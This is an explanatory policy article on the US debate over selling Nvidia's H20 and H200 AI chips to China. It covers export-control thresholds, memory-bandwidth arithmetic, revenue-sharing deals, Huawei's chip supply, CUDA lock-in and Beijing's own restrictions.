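# The debate over selling Nvidia's H20 chips to China

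## What is the H20, and how has US policy on selling it changed?

The H20 is an AI chip that Nvidia, the leading American designer of such chips, introduced in early 2024 for the Chinese market. US export rules kept Nvidia's best chips out of China, so the company designed the H20 to fall just under the limits. It is slow at calculation but very fast at reading its own memory. The US government let Nvidia sell the H20 freely for more than a year, stopped sales in April 2025, reversed that decision in July and asked for a share of the revenue in August. By January 2026 it had opened the way to sales of a far stronger chip, the H200. Each step set off the same argument over whether American chips in Chinese data centres benefit the United States or China more.

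The best-known advocate of sales is Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, who stepped down on November 12, 2026 and was reinstated eleven days later, according to Xinhua's *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director* (2026). David Sacks, a venture capitalist, also argued for sales while he was President Trump's "AI czar" in the White House. He left that post for an outside advisory role in spring 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump says he will appoint a new AI adviser, without providing details* (2026). The critics include two Washington organisations, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank for science and technology policy, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), which works on defence and foreign policy. Another critic is Lennart Heim, an independent researcher who studies the computing power that AI needs and worked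 at the research organisation RAND from January 2024 to December 2025, according to RAND's *Forecasting Like a Pro*.

### Computing speed and memory bandwidth

A language model is a file of billions of numbers, called weights. During training, chips produce these weights by running text through the model, comparing its predictions with what came next, and adjusting the weights slightly, over trillions of tokens (a token is a unit of text, about a short word). Inference is running the finished model to produce output, one token at a time.

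Training and inference make different demands on a chip. In training, the chip processes thousands of tokens together and uses each weight it fetches from memory in many calculations, so computing speed matters most. Engineers measure this speed in teraflops, or trillions of arithmetic operations per second. In inference, each new token depends on the one before, so the chip must reread the weights for every token while doing little arithmetic with each weight. Its speed therefore depends on memory bandwidth, the amount of data it can read from memory per second, measured in terabytes per second. AI chips get this bandwidth from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips right beside the processor, which SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make.

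A rough calculation shows how the H20 can generate text faster than the H100, Nvidia's 2022 flagship, even though the H100 calculates nearly seven times as fast. A model with 70 billion weights at one byte each takes up 70 gigabytes. The H20 reads 4 terabytes per second, so reading all the weights once, to produce one token, takes 17.5 milliseconds. The arithmetic for that token, about two operations per weight, takes less than half a millisecond, so the processor is idle for most of the time. The H100 reads only 3.35 terabytes per second and needs about 21 milliseconds to read the same weights. This gap agrees with the figure IFP gave in spring 2025, that the H20 was 20% faster than the H100 for inference.

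That advantage depends on how a company runs the chip. A provider that answers many users at once can read the model's weights once and use them for everybody, and on these numbers the H100 is faster when it serves more than about 45 users in each pass. Long conversations shift the balance back towards the H20, because the chip must also read a separate record of each user's text.

### The limits of October 2023

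The first US limits, in October 2022, applied to chips that combined high computing speed with fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, an H100 with slower links. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, closed that route. It dropped the links from the test and relied on a measure of calculation alone:

total processing performance = computing speed in teraflops × bit length of the operation

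The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip processes. A chip generally works twice as fast on numbers half as long, so multiplying its speed by the bit length gives about the same result whichever length is used. The H20 runs at 148 teraflops at 16 bits and 296 at 8 bits, and the product is 2,368 in both cases.

BIS added a second measure, performance density, which is total processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without it, a company could have replaced one large processor with several small ones, each under the limit, and connected them in the data centre.

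The main limit covered chips that scored 4,800 or more, and chips that scored 1,600 or more with a density of at least 5.92. Nvidia could ship some chips below that limit to China only after notifying BIS: those scoring 2,400 or more with a density of at least 1.6, and those scoring 1,600 or more with a density of at least 3.2. Neither rule covered the H20, because its score of 2,368 is just below 2,400 and its density of 2.9 is below 3.2.

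| Chip | Total processing performance | Performance density | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | 3.35 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | 4.8 |

Neither measure counts memory, so Nvidia could cut the H20's processor to about a seventh of the H100's speed and still give the chip six stacks of HBM, one more than the H100 has. In *EMERGENCY POD*, an August 2025 episode of the ChinaTalk podcast, Heim described this as the usual game in which the government draws a line and a new chip appears right below it. He granted that the limits still partly worked, since the H20 is not very good for training.

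In December 2024, the United States barred the export of HBM to China as a separate component. IFP pointed out that the same memory could still go to China if Nvidia had already attached it to a processor. It proposed either closing that exception or adding memory bandwidth as a third measure.

### The licence requirement of April 2025

Nvidia sold the H20 through 2024 without a licence, and IFP estimated that roughly a million were in China by spring 2025. Heim recalled that many Biden officials had wanted to act but disagreed among themselves and ran out of time. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent then ordered about 1.3 million more, worth over $16 billion.

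IFP argued that BIS could block the order without writing a new rule, because an existing one forbids exports of such chips for use in Chinese supercomputers. It calculated that the buyers could comply only by spreading the chips over about 500 data centres, with fewer than 2,700 in each, which would make no engineering sense because AI data centres gain so much from scale. This was an inference from the size of the order, but IFP also thought Tencent had probably built a supercomputer covered by the rule, based on Tencent's own account of training a large model.

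On April 9, 2025, the administration sent Nvidia an "is-informed" letter, which lets BIS impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately. The requirement covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth or its links to other chips, so memory speed now helped determine whether a chip needed a licence. The government cited the risk that the chips would end up in a supercomputer, the same ground IFP had urged. Nvidia had stock and supply contracts for a chip it had designed for the Chinese market, and it warned investors of a charge of up to $5.5 billion. It eventually booked $4.5 billion because it found other uses for some of the material.

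### The July reversal and the 15% deal

Huang met Trump at the White House on July 10. Four days later Nvidia announced that it would apply for H20 licences again, with assurances from the administration that it would get them. *Back to the Future*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, traces the explanations officials gave, which do not fit together very well. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American AI technology. He also suggested that the chips were a concession in return for Chinese rare earth magnets, which American factories badly needed. Yet Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told the Senate, just after trade talks in London, that there would be no such exchange.

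Officials now claimed, for the first time, that the April ban had been a bargaining chip. The timing gives this some support, since the letter went out on the day the United States raised its tariffs on China to 125%, shortly after China had put seven rare earths under export control. But in April the government had raised concerns with Nvidia about supercomputers. It may well have had both purposes, though they conflict, because trading the ban away would stop it from denying China computing power.

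Rhodium Group saw a larger policy change behind the bargaining. The Biden administration had set a fixed limit on the chips China could buy, intending the gap with American chips to widen as those improved. Rhodium called this policy "freeze-in-place". The new reasoning pointed to a "sliding scale", which would let Nvidia sell China chips competitive with Huawei's current ones and raise the permitted level as Huawei's chips improved. Under that approach, the H20 would be only the first chip approved for sale.

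In August the government made H20 sales conditional on receiving a share of the revenue. Trump told reporters that he had asked Huang for 20%, for the country, and that Huang had talked him down to 15%. AMD, Nvidia's American rival, accepted the same terms for its own China chip. Trump justified the deal by saying that the H20 was "obsolete" and that Huawei already had an equivalent. Heim disputed this on ChinaTalk. He said the H20's processor was weak, but that Huawei's best chip at the time, the Ascend 910C, read its memory at 3.2 terabytes per second, compared with 4 for the H20, and that Huawei could no longer legally buy that memory.

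Heim thought the number of chips mattered more than their quality: "If I could ask for one thing, please reduce the quantity." By that standard, the government's 15% share of revenue is no substitute for a security concession, such as a cap on volume or memory speed. It neither reduces the number of chips reaching China nor changes what they can do, and the government earns more with each chip Nvidia ships. The deal was also legally uncertain. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and by late August the government had published no regulation to put the deal into force.

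### The opening to the H200

In December 2025 Trump went further and said he would allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers, this time for 25% of the revenue. As the table shows, the H200 matches the H100 in total processing performance and has faster memory than the H20. It is therefore strong for both training and inference, while the H20 is strong only for inference.

The legal machinery followed in January. Janet Egan, a senior fellow who helps direct the think tank's technology programme, and the research associate James Sanders took it apart in CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026). On January 13 BIS introduced case-by-case review for chips below new ceilings, 21,000 in total processing performance and 6.5 terabytes per second in memory bandwidth. Memory had at last entered the published limits, at a level well above anything the H20 or the H200 can do. BIS added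 conditions:

- Sales of each chip to China may not exceed half of its sales in the United States.
- The exporter must certify that Chinese orders will not delay American ones, and that no military-linked or blacklisted user will get access.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they go to China.

The next day Trump put a 25% import tariff on the H200 and on AMD's MI325X. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and the chips could be shipped from there directly to China. The laboratory test requires them to go to the United States first, where they incur the tariff before going on to the Chinese customer. The government thus collects its share of the export sale through an import tariff, a mechanism the August deal lacked. Egan and Sanders thought this approach might avoid the constitutional ban on taxing exports.

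The January rule nominally limits how many chips China can buy, but the limit is generous. Egan and Sanders estimated that Nvidia had sold about two million H200s, about 85% of them to American customers, which would let China buy up to 850,000. Including AMD's chips, the total was equivalent to nearly 900,000 H200s, more than twice what they expected Chinese factories to produce in 2026. They also doubted that the safeguards would hold. Chips can change hands once they are inside China, a Chinese cloud company can rent them to users it has little reason to report, and the administration can lift the cap at any time.

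US regulators approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips, according to ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026). The buyers included Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, all of them on the Pentagon's list of companies with ties to the Chinese military. One licence went to New Matrix, a firm whose registered address turned out to be empty. Deliveries ran well behind approvals because Beijing held back imports. In November 2026 Nvidia stopped shipping Hopper-generation chips, which include the H20 and the H200, to China, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

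## Would selling the H20 keep China on American technology and slow Huawei?

Supporters of sales see Nvidia and Huawei as competing for China's AI chip market, where a customer who cannot buy from one will buy from the other. "We don't want to create demand for Huawei," Sacks said in July 2025, as Combs reported in *Nvidia defends H20 GPU sales to China amid criticism from Democratic senators*. He gave a fuller version of the argument in a December 2025 radio interview, Hewitt's *David Sacks, President Trump’s Czar On AI* (2025), where he was defending the H200 decision but applied the same reasoning to the H20. He said that selling China older Nvidia chips takes market share from Huawei and deprives it of revenue it could use to expand. Sales also, he argued, keep several hundred thousand Chinese AI developers on CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, when they would otherwise start writing for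 Huawei's chips. He added that China is the world's second-largest chip market, and that if Huawei had it to itself, it could grow large enough to export cheap chips everywhere.

Huang put more weight on developers. GamesBeat's *Nvidia CEO takes a shot at U.S. policy* quotes him as saying in May 2025, while announcing the cost of the April halt, that "the platform that wins the AI developers wins AI." He said that half the world's AI researchers were in China and that a $50 billion market had closed to American companies. He argued that China already had the computing power to train and run advanced models, so the open question was whose platform it would use.

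Together they rely on four premises:

1. Each H20 that Nvidia sells in China replaces a chip that Huawei would have sold.
2. Losing those sales slows Huawei down.
3. Chinese developers who can buy the H20 stay on CUDA.
4. Their dependence on CUDA benefits the United States.

Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that a shortage of American chips enlarges Huawei's potential market, both in China and abroad, which gives China a reason to spend more on its own chips. Huawei also has a huge number of phones and other devices in use outside the United States, which would help it sell data-centre chips in those countries if its chips came close to Nvidia's.

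### Huawei's output and the shortage of chips

An H20 can replace a Huawei chip only if Huawei has one to sell. In June 2025 the Commerce Department estimated that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. On ChinaTalk, Heim compared this with projections that Nvidia would sell a million H20s. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, cites two other estimates of Chinese output: 300,000 to 400,000 from people familiar with Huawei's plans, and 200,000 to 300,000 from the research firm SemiAnalysis.

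SemiAnalysis blamed the low figure on a shortage of memory. Huawei could produce as many as 1.5 million dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, but it did not have enough HBM to turn most of them into finished chips. It is also unclear how many of the dies came from Chinese factories, since TSMC had illicitly made nearly three million for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. SMIC, the leading Chinese manufacturer, cannot buy the most advanced chipmaking machines. McGuire says this has kept it at "7-nanometre" manufacturing technology, which Nvidia last used for a chip released in 2020.

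For 2026 there are forecasts and some scattered claims by Huawei. McGuire assumed Huawei would make one million chips, then tested a very generous two million. Even then, Huawei would produce only about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. Huawei said in September that over 1,000 "supernodes" of its Ascend 910C were in use, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). If each has 384 chips, as Huawei's CloudMatrix model does, that is more than 384,000 chips, though Huawei did not make them all in one year. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek plans to put at least 160,000 of the newer Ascend 950DT into a single data centre, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). That is four-fifths of the Commerce Department's estimate for all of China in 2025, so output has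 probably grown a lot.

Demand has still outrun Huawei's supply. Huawei had sold out of the 910C in China by August 2026, according to *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026). In September the company admitted that supply could not keep up (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*), and The Straits Times reported that Huawei had raised the price of the 950DT by 60%, citing tight component supplies. Memory is still a weak point. In late November no Chinese company was making HBM in volume, and Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the source, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026).

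A company that sells everything it can make loses few sales to imports. Suppose Chinese companies want 1.5 million chips in a year, Huawei can make 400,000, and one H20 does the work of one Ascend. Nvidia could then sell 1.1 million H20s before taking any orders from Huawei. In *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong*, ITIF, a think tank that supports sales, disputes the shortage, arguing that China had a surplus of computing capacity after a surge in data-centre construction. If so, imports would displace Huawei's chips from the start, but a surplus is hard to reconcile with a 60% price rise.

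That price rise suggests that imports could hurt Huawei in another way. With a million H20s on the market, Huawei might sell just as many chips but would find it harder to charge as much for them. This supports a weaker version of Sacks's point about revenue, that imports would reduce Huawei's profit on each chip.

### Would less revenue slow Huawei?

Extra revenue helps Huawei only if it can spend the money on what it lacks. It is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced manufacturing capacity, and US and allied export controls stop it from simply buying the memory or the machines abroad. It can pay for research into replacements, but so can the Chinese government. *Acceleration or Autonomy*, a study of the Chinese debate by Wang and Delach, two student analysts at Georgetown University, reports that the government has offered the country's chip industry as much as $70 billion.

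Heim also argued on ChinaTalk that Beijing treats a domestic chip industry as an existential priority and will support it whether or not Nvidia is in the market. He added that AI chips drive only a small part of the progress in chip manufacturing. Manufacturers usually introduce a new process for smartphones first, so SMIC would keep improving by making chips for Huawei's phones and could later use the better process for AI chips. He compared Nvidia with Volkswagen, which sold cars in China for years without stopping the rise of BYD, though he conceded that Volkswagen made a great deal of money in the meantime.

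Huawei's timetable partly supports the Brookings argument. In December 2025 McGuire expected no Huawei chip to beat the H200 until the Ascend 960, due at the end of 2027. Peddie reported that Huawei has since moved the training version of that chip forward by three quarters. Some analysts already consider the Ascend 950 series roughly comparable to the H200 by certain measures, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). Huawei is improving faster than McGuire expected, at least in design.

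It is much less clear that selling the H20 would have prevented this. Chinese chipmakers have been trying to become self-sufficient since 2019, when the United States cut Huawei off from some of the most powerful chips. Heim agreed that American policy had pushed Huawei into making its own chips, but thought there was "no going back". Chinese cloud companies had no reason to trust the supply of H20s, so they were buying Ascend chips as insurance even while ordering from Nvidia.

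Huawei is also not close to flooding the world with cheap chips, as Sacks feared it would. It is exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt. But ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports that Huawei executive Eric Xu said in autumn 2026 that the company could not even meet Chinese demand and had no plans yet to expand abroad beyond a limited number of customers. Until that changes, its phones and other devices abroad will do little to help it sell data-centre chips.

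### CUDA and the cost of leaving it

CUDA is the software layer between an AI developer's program and an Nvidia chip. It includes ready-made code for common calculations and tools for making programs run faster. Huawei's equivalent is CANN. ITIF points out that CUDA works directly with PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX, the popular frameworks for writing AI models, while CANN works most directly with Huawei's own framework, MindSpore. Switching between CUDA and CANN can cause expensive delays, and developers who have switched may not want to switch back.

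Heim accepted that the move is painful but said to treat it as a one-time difficulty. Google went through it when it moved to its own chips, and he expected Chinese companies to do so eventually. His view of the mechanism is close to ITIF's, but they disagree about whether China would leave CUDA anyway. Nvidia loses those developers for good because of the ban if the ban is what forces the move. But if Beijing will force the move regardless, H20 sales only delay it, and China gets the computing power in the meantime.

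Chinese commentators take the lock-in seriously. Wang and Delach cite a July 2025 interview in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party newspaper, which warned that Nvidia uses CUDA to lock in customers and called for a Chinese alternative. This supports Huang's claim that CUDA is valuable, but it also gives Beijing a reason to keep the H20 out, which Lutnick's talk of addiction probably strengthened.

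The Straits Times reported that by September 2026 the leading Chinese labs were still training largely on Nvidia chips but running their finished models more on domestic ones. Huawei's chip-design arm, HiSilicon, says that leading labs care less about CUDA than they did two years ago, though it has an obvious interest in saying so. Researchers constantly change their training code, so they benefit most from mature software, whereas engineers can adapt a finished model to a new chip and then run it for months. Labs therefore depend on CUDA most for training and least for inference, but the H20 is poor at training and good at inference. The H200 is much better suited to keeping Chinese developers on CUDA.

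Even if China stayed on CUDA, it would not necessarily do what the United States wants. Heim pointed out that a chip comes with no values or conditions attached, and its owner can run anything on it. He preferred that Chinese companies rent computing power from American cloud services, which was already legal and would let the provider cut off a customer linked to the military.

Selling chips gives Washington some leverage, since it can threaten to stop, but each use of that leverage gives Chinese companies more reason to reduce their dependence on American chips. Washington carried out the threat in April 2025, leaving Chinese companies that had built on the H20 exposed to a loss of supply. Wang and Delach found that Chinese commentary often cited this as a lesson in the risk of relying on American chips. The state newspaper *Economic Daily* argued in December that a temporary relaxation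 could not repair the loss of trust.

### Huang's figures for market share

Huang's main evidence that the controls had backfired was the decline in Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market. In May 2025 he said it had fallen from nearly 95% at the start of the Biden administration to 50%, according to SpaceDaily's *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a 'failure'* (2025). He argued that the controls had given Chinese companies "the spirit, the energy and the government support" to catch up.

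Jordan Schneider, the host of ChinaTalk, was sceptical. He said that Nvidia had never published the numbers behind the claim, and that a company's share can fall without any rival growing. Suppose Nvidia starts with sales of 95 and its rivals with 5. Its share falls to 50% if its own sales drop to 5 and its rivals' sales don't change, but the whole market then shrinks by 90%. Its share also falls to 50% if its own sales stay at 95 and its rivals' sales rise from 5 to 95. Huang's conclusion follows only if something like the second case happened. ITdaily reported that the market had not shrunk and that investment by Chinese companies explained the fall in Nvidia's share, but it gave no figures either.

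The Chinese orders for 1.3 million H20s make it unlikely that the market collapsed as much as Schneider guessed. But the controls probably kept it smaller than it would otherwise have been, because Nvidia lost sales of its best chips and Huawei could not make enough to fill the gap. Nvidia's share could then fall a long way even though Huawei gained far fewer sales than Nvidia lost.

The timing of Huang's figure is also awkward for his argument, because Nvidia's share had fallen to 50% by May 2025 even though it could sell the H20 freely until April. Supporters of sales can answer that Chinese customers rejected a deliberately weakened chip and would have stayed for a better one. That may be right, but it is an argument for selling a stronger chip than the H20.

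By October 2025, Huang was saying that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero, as Ma (2025) reported in *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China*. He was probably referring to new sales at the time. According to ABC News, the brokerage Bernstein estimated Nvidia's share for 2025 as a whole at about 40%, roughly the same as Huawei's. For 2026, it forecast 8% for Nvidia and 50% for Huawei. That leaves about 42% of the market to other suppliers, so a customer Nvidia loses does not always go to Huawei.

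### How Beijing kept Nvidia's chips out

Beijing had begun to discourage H20 purchases by spring 2025, with energy-efficiency guidance that set a target of 0.5 teraflops per watt, above the H20's 0.37. Chinese companies ignored the guidance and kept ordering the chip, according to ChinaTalk.

The pressure grew after Washington reopened sales in July. About a week later, the Ministry of State Security warned the public about spying through foreign-made chips. The Cyberspace Administration then summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" in the H20, hidden features that would let outsiders control or disable it. Nvidia denied the accusation. State television covered the story on August 9, and in September Beijing told the country's biggest technology companies to stop buying Nvidia chips, as Axios reported in *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025).

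Chris Miller, who wrote the book *Chip War*, offered three explanations on ChinaTalk for China's refusal of the H20 and thought that all of them might be true. The security services may have had real fears about the chips, since Congress was discussing a bill to make exported chips report their location. Officials may also have wanted to steer buyers to Huawei, or to press Nvidia to lobby Washington to allow sales of better chips. McGuire called the refusal "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to obtain more advanced chips.

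Beijing later restricted the better chip too, which suggests that bargaining was not the whole explanation. Sacks conceded in the December interview that Beijing seemed unwilling to let Nvidia's chips in, and he took this as a sign that it understood their effect on Huawei as he did. If he was right, an American export licence could achieve very little by itself. The July reversal had already done little for the H20. Three months later, Huang put Nvidia's share in China at zero.

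China has restricted purchases of the H200 without banning them completely. In early 2026 Beijing authorised purchases of 400,000 H200s by Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to Wang and Delach, but the companies did not immediately place orders. By July, Chinese officials were telling companies they could buy limited quantities for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all, and should give priority to domestic processors for inference. The first deliveries followed in August under case-by-case licences, and companies had to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland, as James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

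In early November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. On mainland China's unofficial market, the price of a server with eight H200s had roughly tripled in a year to more than 6 million yuan, so customers clearly wanted the chips their government was holding back.

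Reuters reported that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026. Based on what H200 servers cost before prices tripled, that would buy roughly 60,000 to 80,000 H200s, so the quarter's sales can account for only a small part of the Hong Kong stockpile. On November 17, five days after Huang's resignation, interim chief executive Colette Kress announced that shipments had stopped. She did not explain why or say whether they would resume.

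### Two governments restricting the same trade

None of this is a clean test of American policy, because it doesn't isolate the effect of competition from Nvidia on Huawei's progress. Competition was closest to open from early 2024 to April 2025, when Chinese companies could buy the H20 freely. But the United States was then holding back both companies by keeping Nvidia's better chips out of China and the best manufacturing equipment away from Chinese factories. The American ban that followed lasted only three months, too short for Huawei to build new capacity in response. Since September 2025, Nvidia's low sales have reflected Chinese restrictions at least as much as American ones.

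The two sets of restrictions also influenced each other. ServerNews describes the push towards domestic chips as an emergency response to the H20 ban, which supports Huang's view that Washington caused the damage. Heim would reply that Beijing wanted its own chips long before the H20 existed. Sales figures cannot show who is right, because nobody can observe what Beijing would have done if Washington had not restricted the H20.

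Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics card, a less powerful product that complies with the export rules, may provide a better test. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of the cards, at a combined list price of over $35 billion, according to AsiaOne. The orders suggest that large Chinese companies still want Nvidia's products even as Huawei sells out of its own. If Beijing admits the cards in bulk, observers should be able to see whether Huawei loses orders or has to give up its 60% price rise.

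## How much would the H20 add to China's AI capability?

H20 sales put computing power into Chinese data centres, whatever their effect on Huawei. The orders that Washington stopped in April 2025 amounted to several times Huawei's output for the year when measured by memory bandwidth, but the two may have been nearly equal in computing speed.

In July 2025 the chair of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that the H20 significantly outperformed anything Huawei could produce (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). Heim's comparison on ChinaTalk supports this claim only for memory.

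### One user or many

A chip rereads all of a model's weights for every token because its processor can hold only a tiny part of them at a time. For a single user, this sets a ceiling:

tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ size of the weights

Running the 70-gigabyte model from the earlier example, the H20 can generate at most 57 tokens a second, compared with at most about 48 for the H100 and 46 for Huawei's Ascend 910C. IFP took its figure for the H20's 20% advantage over the H100 from a November 2023 SemiAnalysis article, published before Nvidia had introduced the H20.

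The formula leaves out the stored record of the user's text, which the chip must also read, and any data sent between chips that share a model. It also ignores software, and so overstates the performance of Huawei's chips. Based on bandwidth alone, the 910C should reach about 95% of the H100's speed. Venkat Somala's March 2025 article *Ban the H20* reports that DeepSeek reached about 60% after optimising its code.

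When an H20 serves more than a few dozen users at once, its slow processor limits how fast it can generate text. At 8-bit precision, it can produce about 2,100 tokens a second across all users, while the H100 can reach about 14,000.

Providers can't always serve such large groups, because each user's record takes up memory. The H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory and the H100 has 80, so a 70-gigabyte model leaves 26 gigabytes free on the H20 and 10 on the H100. In long conversations, the records can take up more memory than the model. Somala says chips typically use only about 10% of their computing speed when generating text, compared with 30–50% in training, so much of the H100's extra speed goes unused. DeepSeek has found a way to shrink the records by over 90%, which favors chips with faster processors in short and medium-length conversations, but memory still limits the longest ones.

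### Why running a model now helps to improve it

When the first US limits came out in 2022, developers were improving their models mainly by training larger ones. By spring 2025, IFP and Somala were arguing that inference had become part of development too. Reasoning models write long workings before they answer and tend to do better the more they write. Agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, call a model repeatedly and build up a long history. Developers also have a strong model write worked solutions, train the next model on them, and then use the new model to write better ones.

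IFP cited an estimate that inference would use 4.5 times as much computing power as training by 2026. Heim thought reasoning models had made the H20 even more important, because they produce many tokens, which is the task the chip does best.

This argument applies better to long reasoning and agents with long histories, which suit the H20's memory, than to generating training data in bulk. In bulk generation, nobody is waiting for an answer, so a lab can run hundreds of requests at once, and computing speed becomes the limit again.

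Part of Somala's evidence also weakens his case for a ban. He points out that a chip one generation old may still deliver 60–70% of current inference performance, and that China had many underused chips from a buying spree in 2023, too scattered for training large models but usable for inference. If so, an extra H20 would add less than it would in a country without such a stock. But ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent were prepared to spend $16 billion on more H20s, so they evidently didn't think they had enough chips.

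### Counting the chips

IFP calculated the figure of 1.3 million H20s by dividing the $16 billion by a price of roughly $12,000 each. The table compares that order with the 200,000 AI chips the Commerce Department expected China to make in 2025 and the 850,000 H200s that Egan and Sanders of CNAS calculated China could buy under the January 2026 rule.

| Chips | Total memory bandwidth (million terabytes per second) | Total computing speed at 16 bits (million teraflops) |
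|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million H20s | 5.2 | 192 |
| 200,000 Ascend 910Cs | 0.64 | 156, assuming 780 teraflops each |
| 850,000 H200s | 4.1 | 840 |

The H20s have about eight times the Ascends' total bandwidth but only about 1.2 times their total computing speed. The computing ratio is less certain because it depends on an assumed speed for the 910C. If the 910C ran at half that speed, the ratio would be about 2.5. The total computing speeds would be equal if each Ascend were almost as fast as an H100.

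The number of Huawei chips is also uncertain. The highest estimate for 2025, 400,000, would cut the bandwidth ratio to four to one and put Huawei ahead on computing speed. But treating every Ascend as a 910C is generous to Huawei, since Somala reports that the company planned to make three 910Bs for every 910C that year. If the 910C reaches only 60% of the H100's inference speed and the H20 reaches 120%, one H20 is as fast as two 910Cs, and the order would provide 13 times the inference capacity of Huawei's 200,000 chips. This ratio is only a rough guide because it combines results from different conditions.

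IFP also described the order as over six times the size of Colossus, the Memphis data centre built by Elon Musk's company xAI, which was then the world's largest AI cluster. That comparison is based on the number of chips, but Colossus used H100s, and 1.3 million H20s calculate only about as fast as 195,000 H100s. For training, the whole order was therefore equivalent to roughly one Colossus, divided among three companies. For generating text for one user at a time, it was equivalent to nearly eight Colossuses.

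The H200 quota would give China slightly less bandwidth than the H20 order but more than four times the computing speed. Anyone who objected to the H20 because of its effect on Chinese AI has a much stronger reason to object to the H200.

### Supercomputers and Tencent's training

IFP's legal case against the order depended on whether the buyers would build supercomputers. US rules define a supercomputer as a system that reaches 200,000 teraflops at 32 bits within 41,600 cubic feet. IFP put the H20's performance at 74 teraflops, so about 2,700 chips would reach that threshold, and it estimated they would fill only about 15,300 cubic feet, including the aisles.

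The 74-teraflop figure is for TF32, a format that uses fewer than 32 bits. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the H20 reaches 44 teraflops, which raises the threshold to about 4,500 chips. The three buyers would then have needed about 300 separate sites to stay legal, rather than IFP's 500, but building data centres that way would still be implausible.

IFP concluded that Tencent had probably already used more chips than the rule allows to train Hunyuan-Large, a language model that reportedly took 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations. At full speed, 2,700 H20s, the most the rule allows, would need about 100 days to train it. Real clusters run well below full speed, so IFP estimated four to nine months, probably nearer nine. DeepSeek says it trained a model of about the same size in less than two months, and IFP thought Tencent had probably not waited as long as its estimate for 2,700 chips.

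The weak point in IFP's argument is that Tencent may not have used H20s for the main training. The company's published instructions mention the chip but cover only fine-tuning, a later and much shorter stage in which developers adapt an already trained model. IFP acknowledged this and pointed to an independent analysis that agreed with its reading. The instructions do at least suggest that Tencent used H20s to develop models as well as run them.

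A large enough cluster of H20s could train a large AI model, but it would be expensive, and a company that could get better chips would use those. Ten thousand H20s running at 40% of full speed could train Hunyuan-Large in about ten weeks. A model that takes ten times as many operations would need 100,000 chips to finish in the same time, and the cost of connecting and powering them would grow accordingly. Heim added that CUDA gives the H20 an edge over Huawei's chips, which also overheat.

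### Use by the Chinese military

On July 28, 2025, twenty policy experts and former officials urged Lutnick to restore the ban, in a letter on the website of Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an AI policy group. They included Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, Tim Fist of IFP and Liza Tobin of CNAS. Michael Brown of ITIF also signed, though ITIF has supported sales. The signatories relied on IFP to say that the H20 beats the H100 at inference, so the letter adds no independent evidence for this claim.

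The signatories mainly added a military argument. Beijing adapts commercial technology for its armed forces under a policy called "military-civil fusion". The signatories expected the People's Liberation Army to use H20s and the models running on them for autonomous weapons, surveillance and battlefield decisions. They quoted the State Department as saying that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence services. On ChinaTalk, Schneider mentioned press reports of a public tender in which part of the army asked for H20s.

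The Chinese military very likely wants these chips, but stopping further sales may not prevent it from getting them. About a million H20s were already in China, and the government could give the military priority access to those. The shortage would then fall mainly on commercial users. A ban would affect the military more by slowing Chinese AI companies, whose models it can also use, than by denying it chips.

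The signatories also argued that each H20 takes up components and packaging capacity that Nvidia could use to make Blackwell chips for American customers. This argument applies more to future production than to the H20s Nvidia had already built and the parts it had ordered, much of which it had to write off after the April ban.

### Would a ban provoke China?

Some of the best arguments for selling the H20 accept that it is a good chip. Anton Leicht sets out one such argument, without endorsing it, in *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports*. He says that since 2022 Washington has tried to stop China from developing the most advanced models while leaving it free to use AI in its economy. Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, said in Beijing in 2024 that the United States was not trying to hold China back. Chinese strategy has since concentrated on spreading AI through the economy, which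 requires a lot of inference. On this argument, a ban on an inference chip would look like an attack on Chinese growth, and Beijing might wonder what Washington would restrict next.

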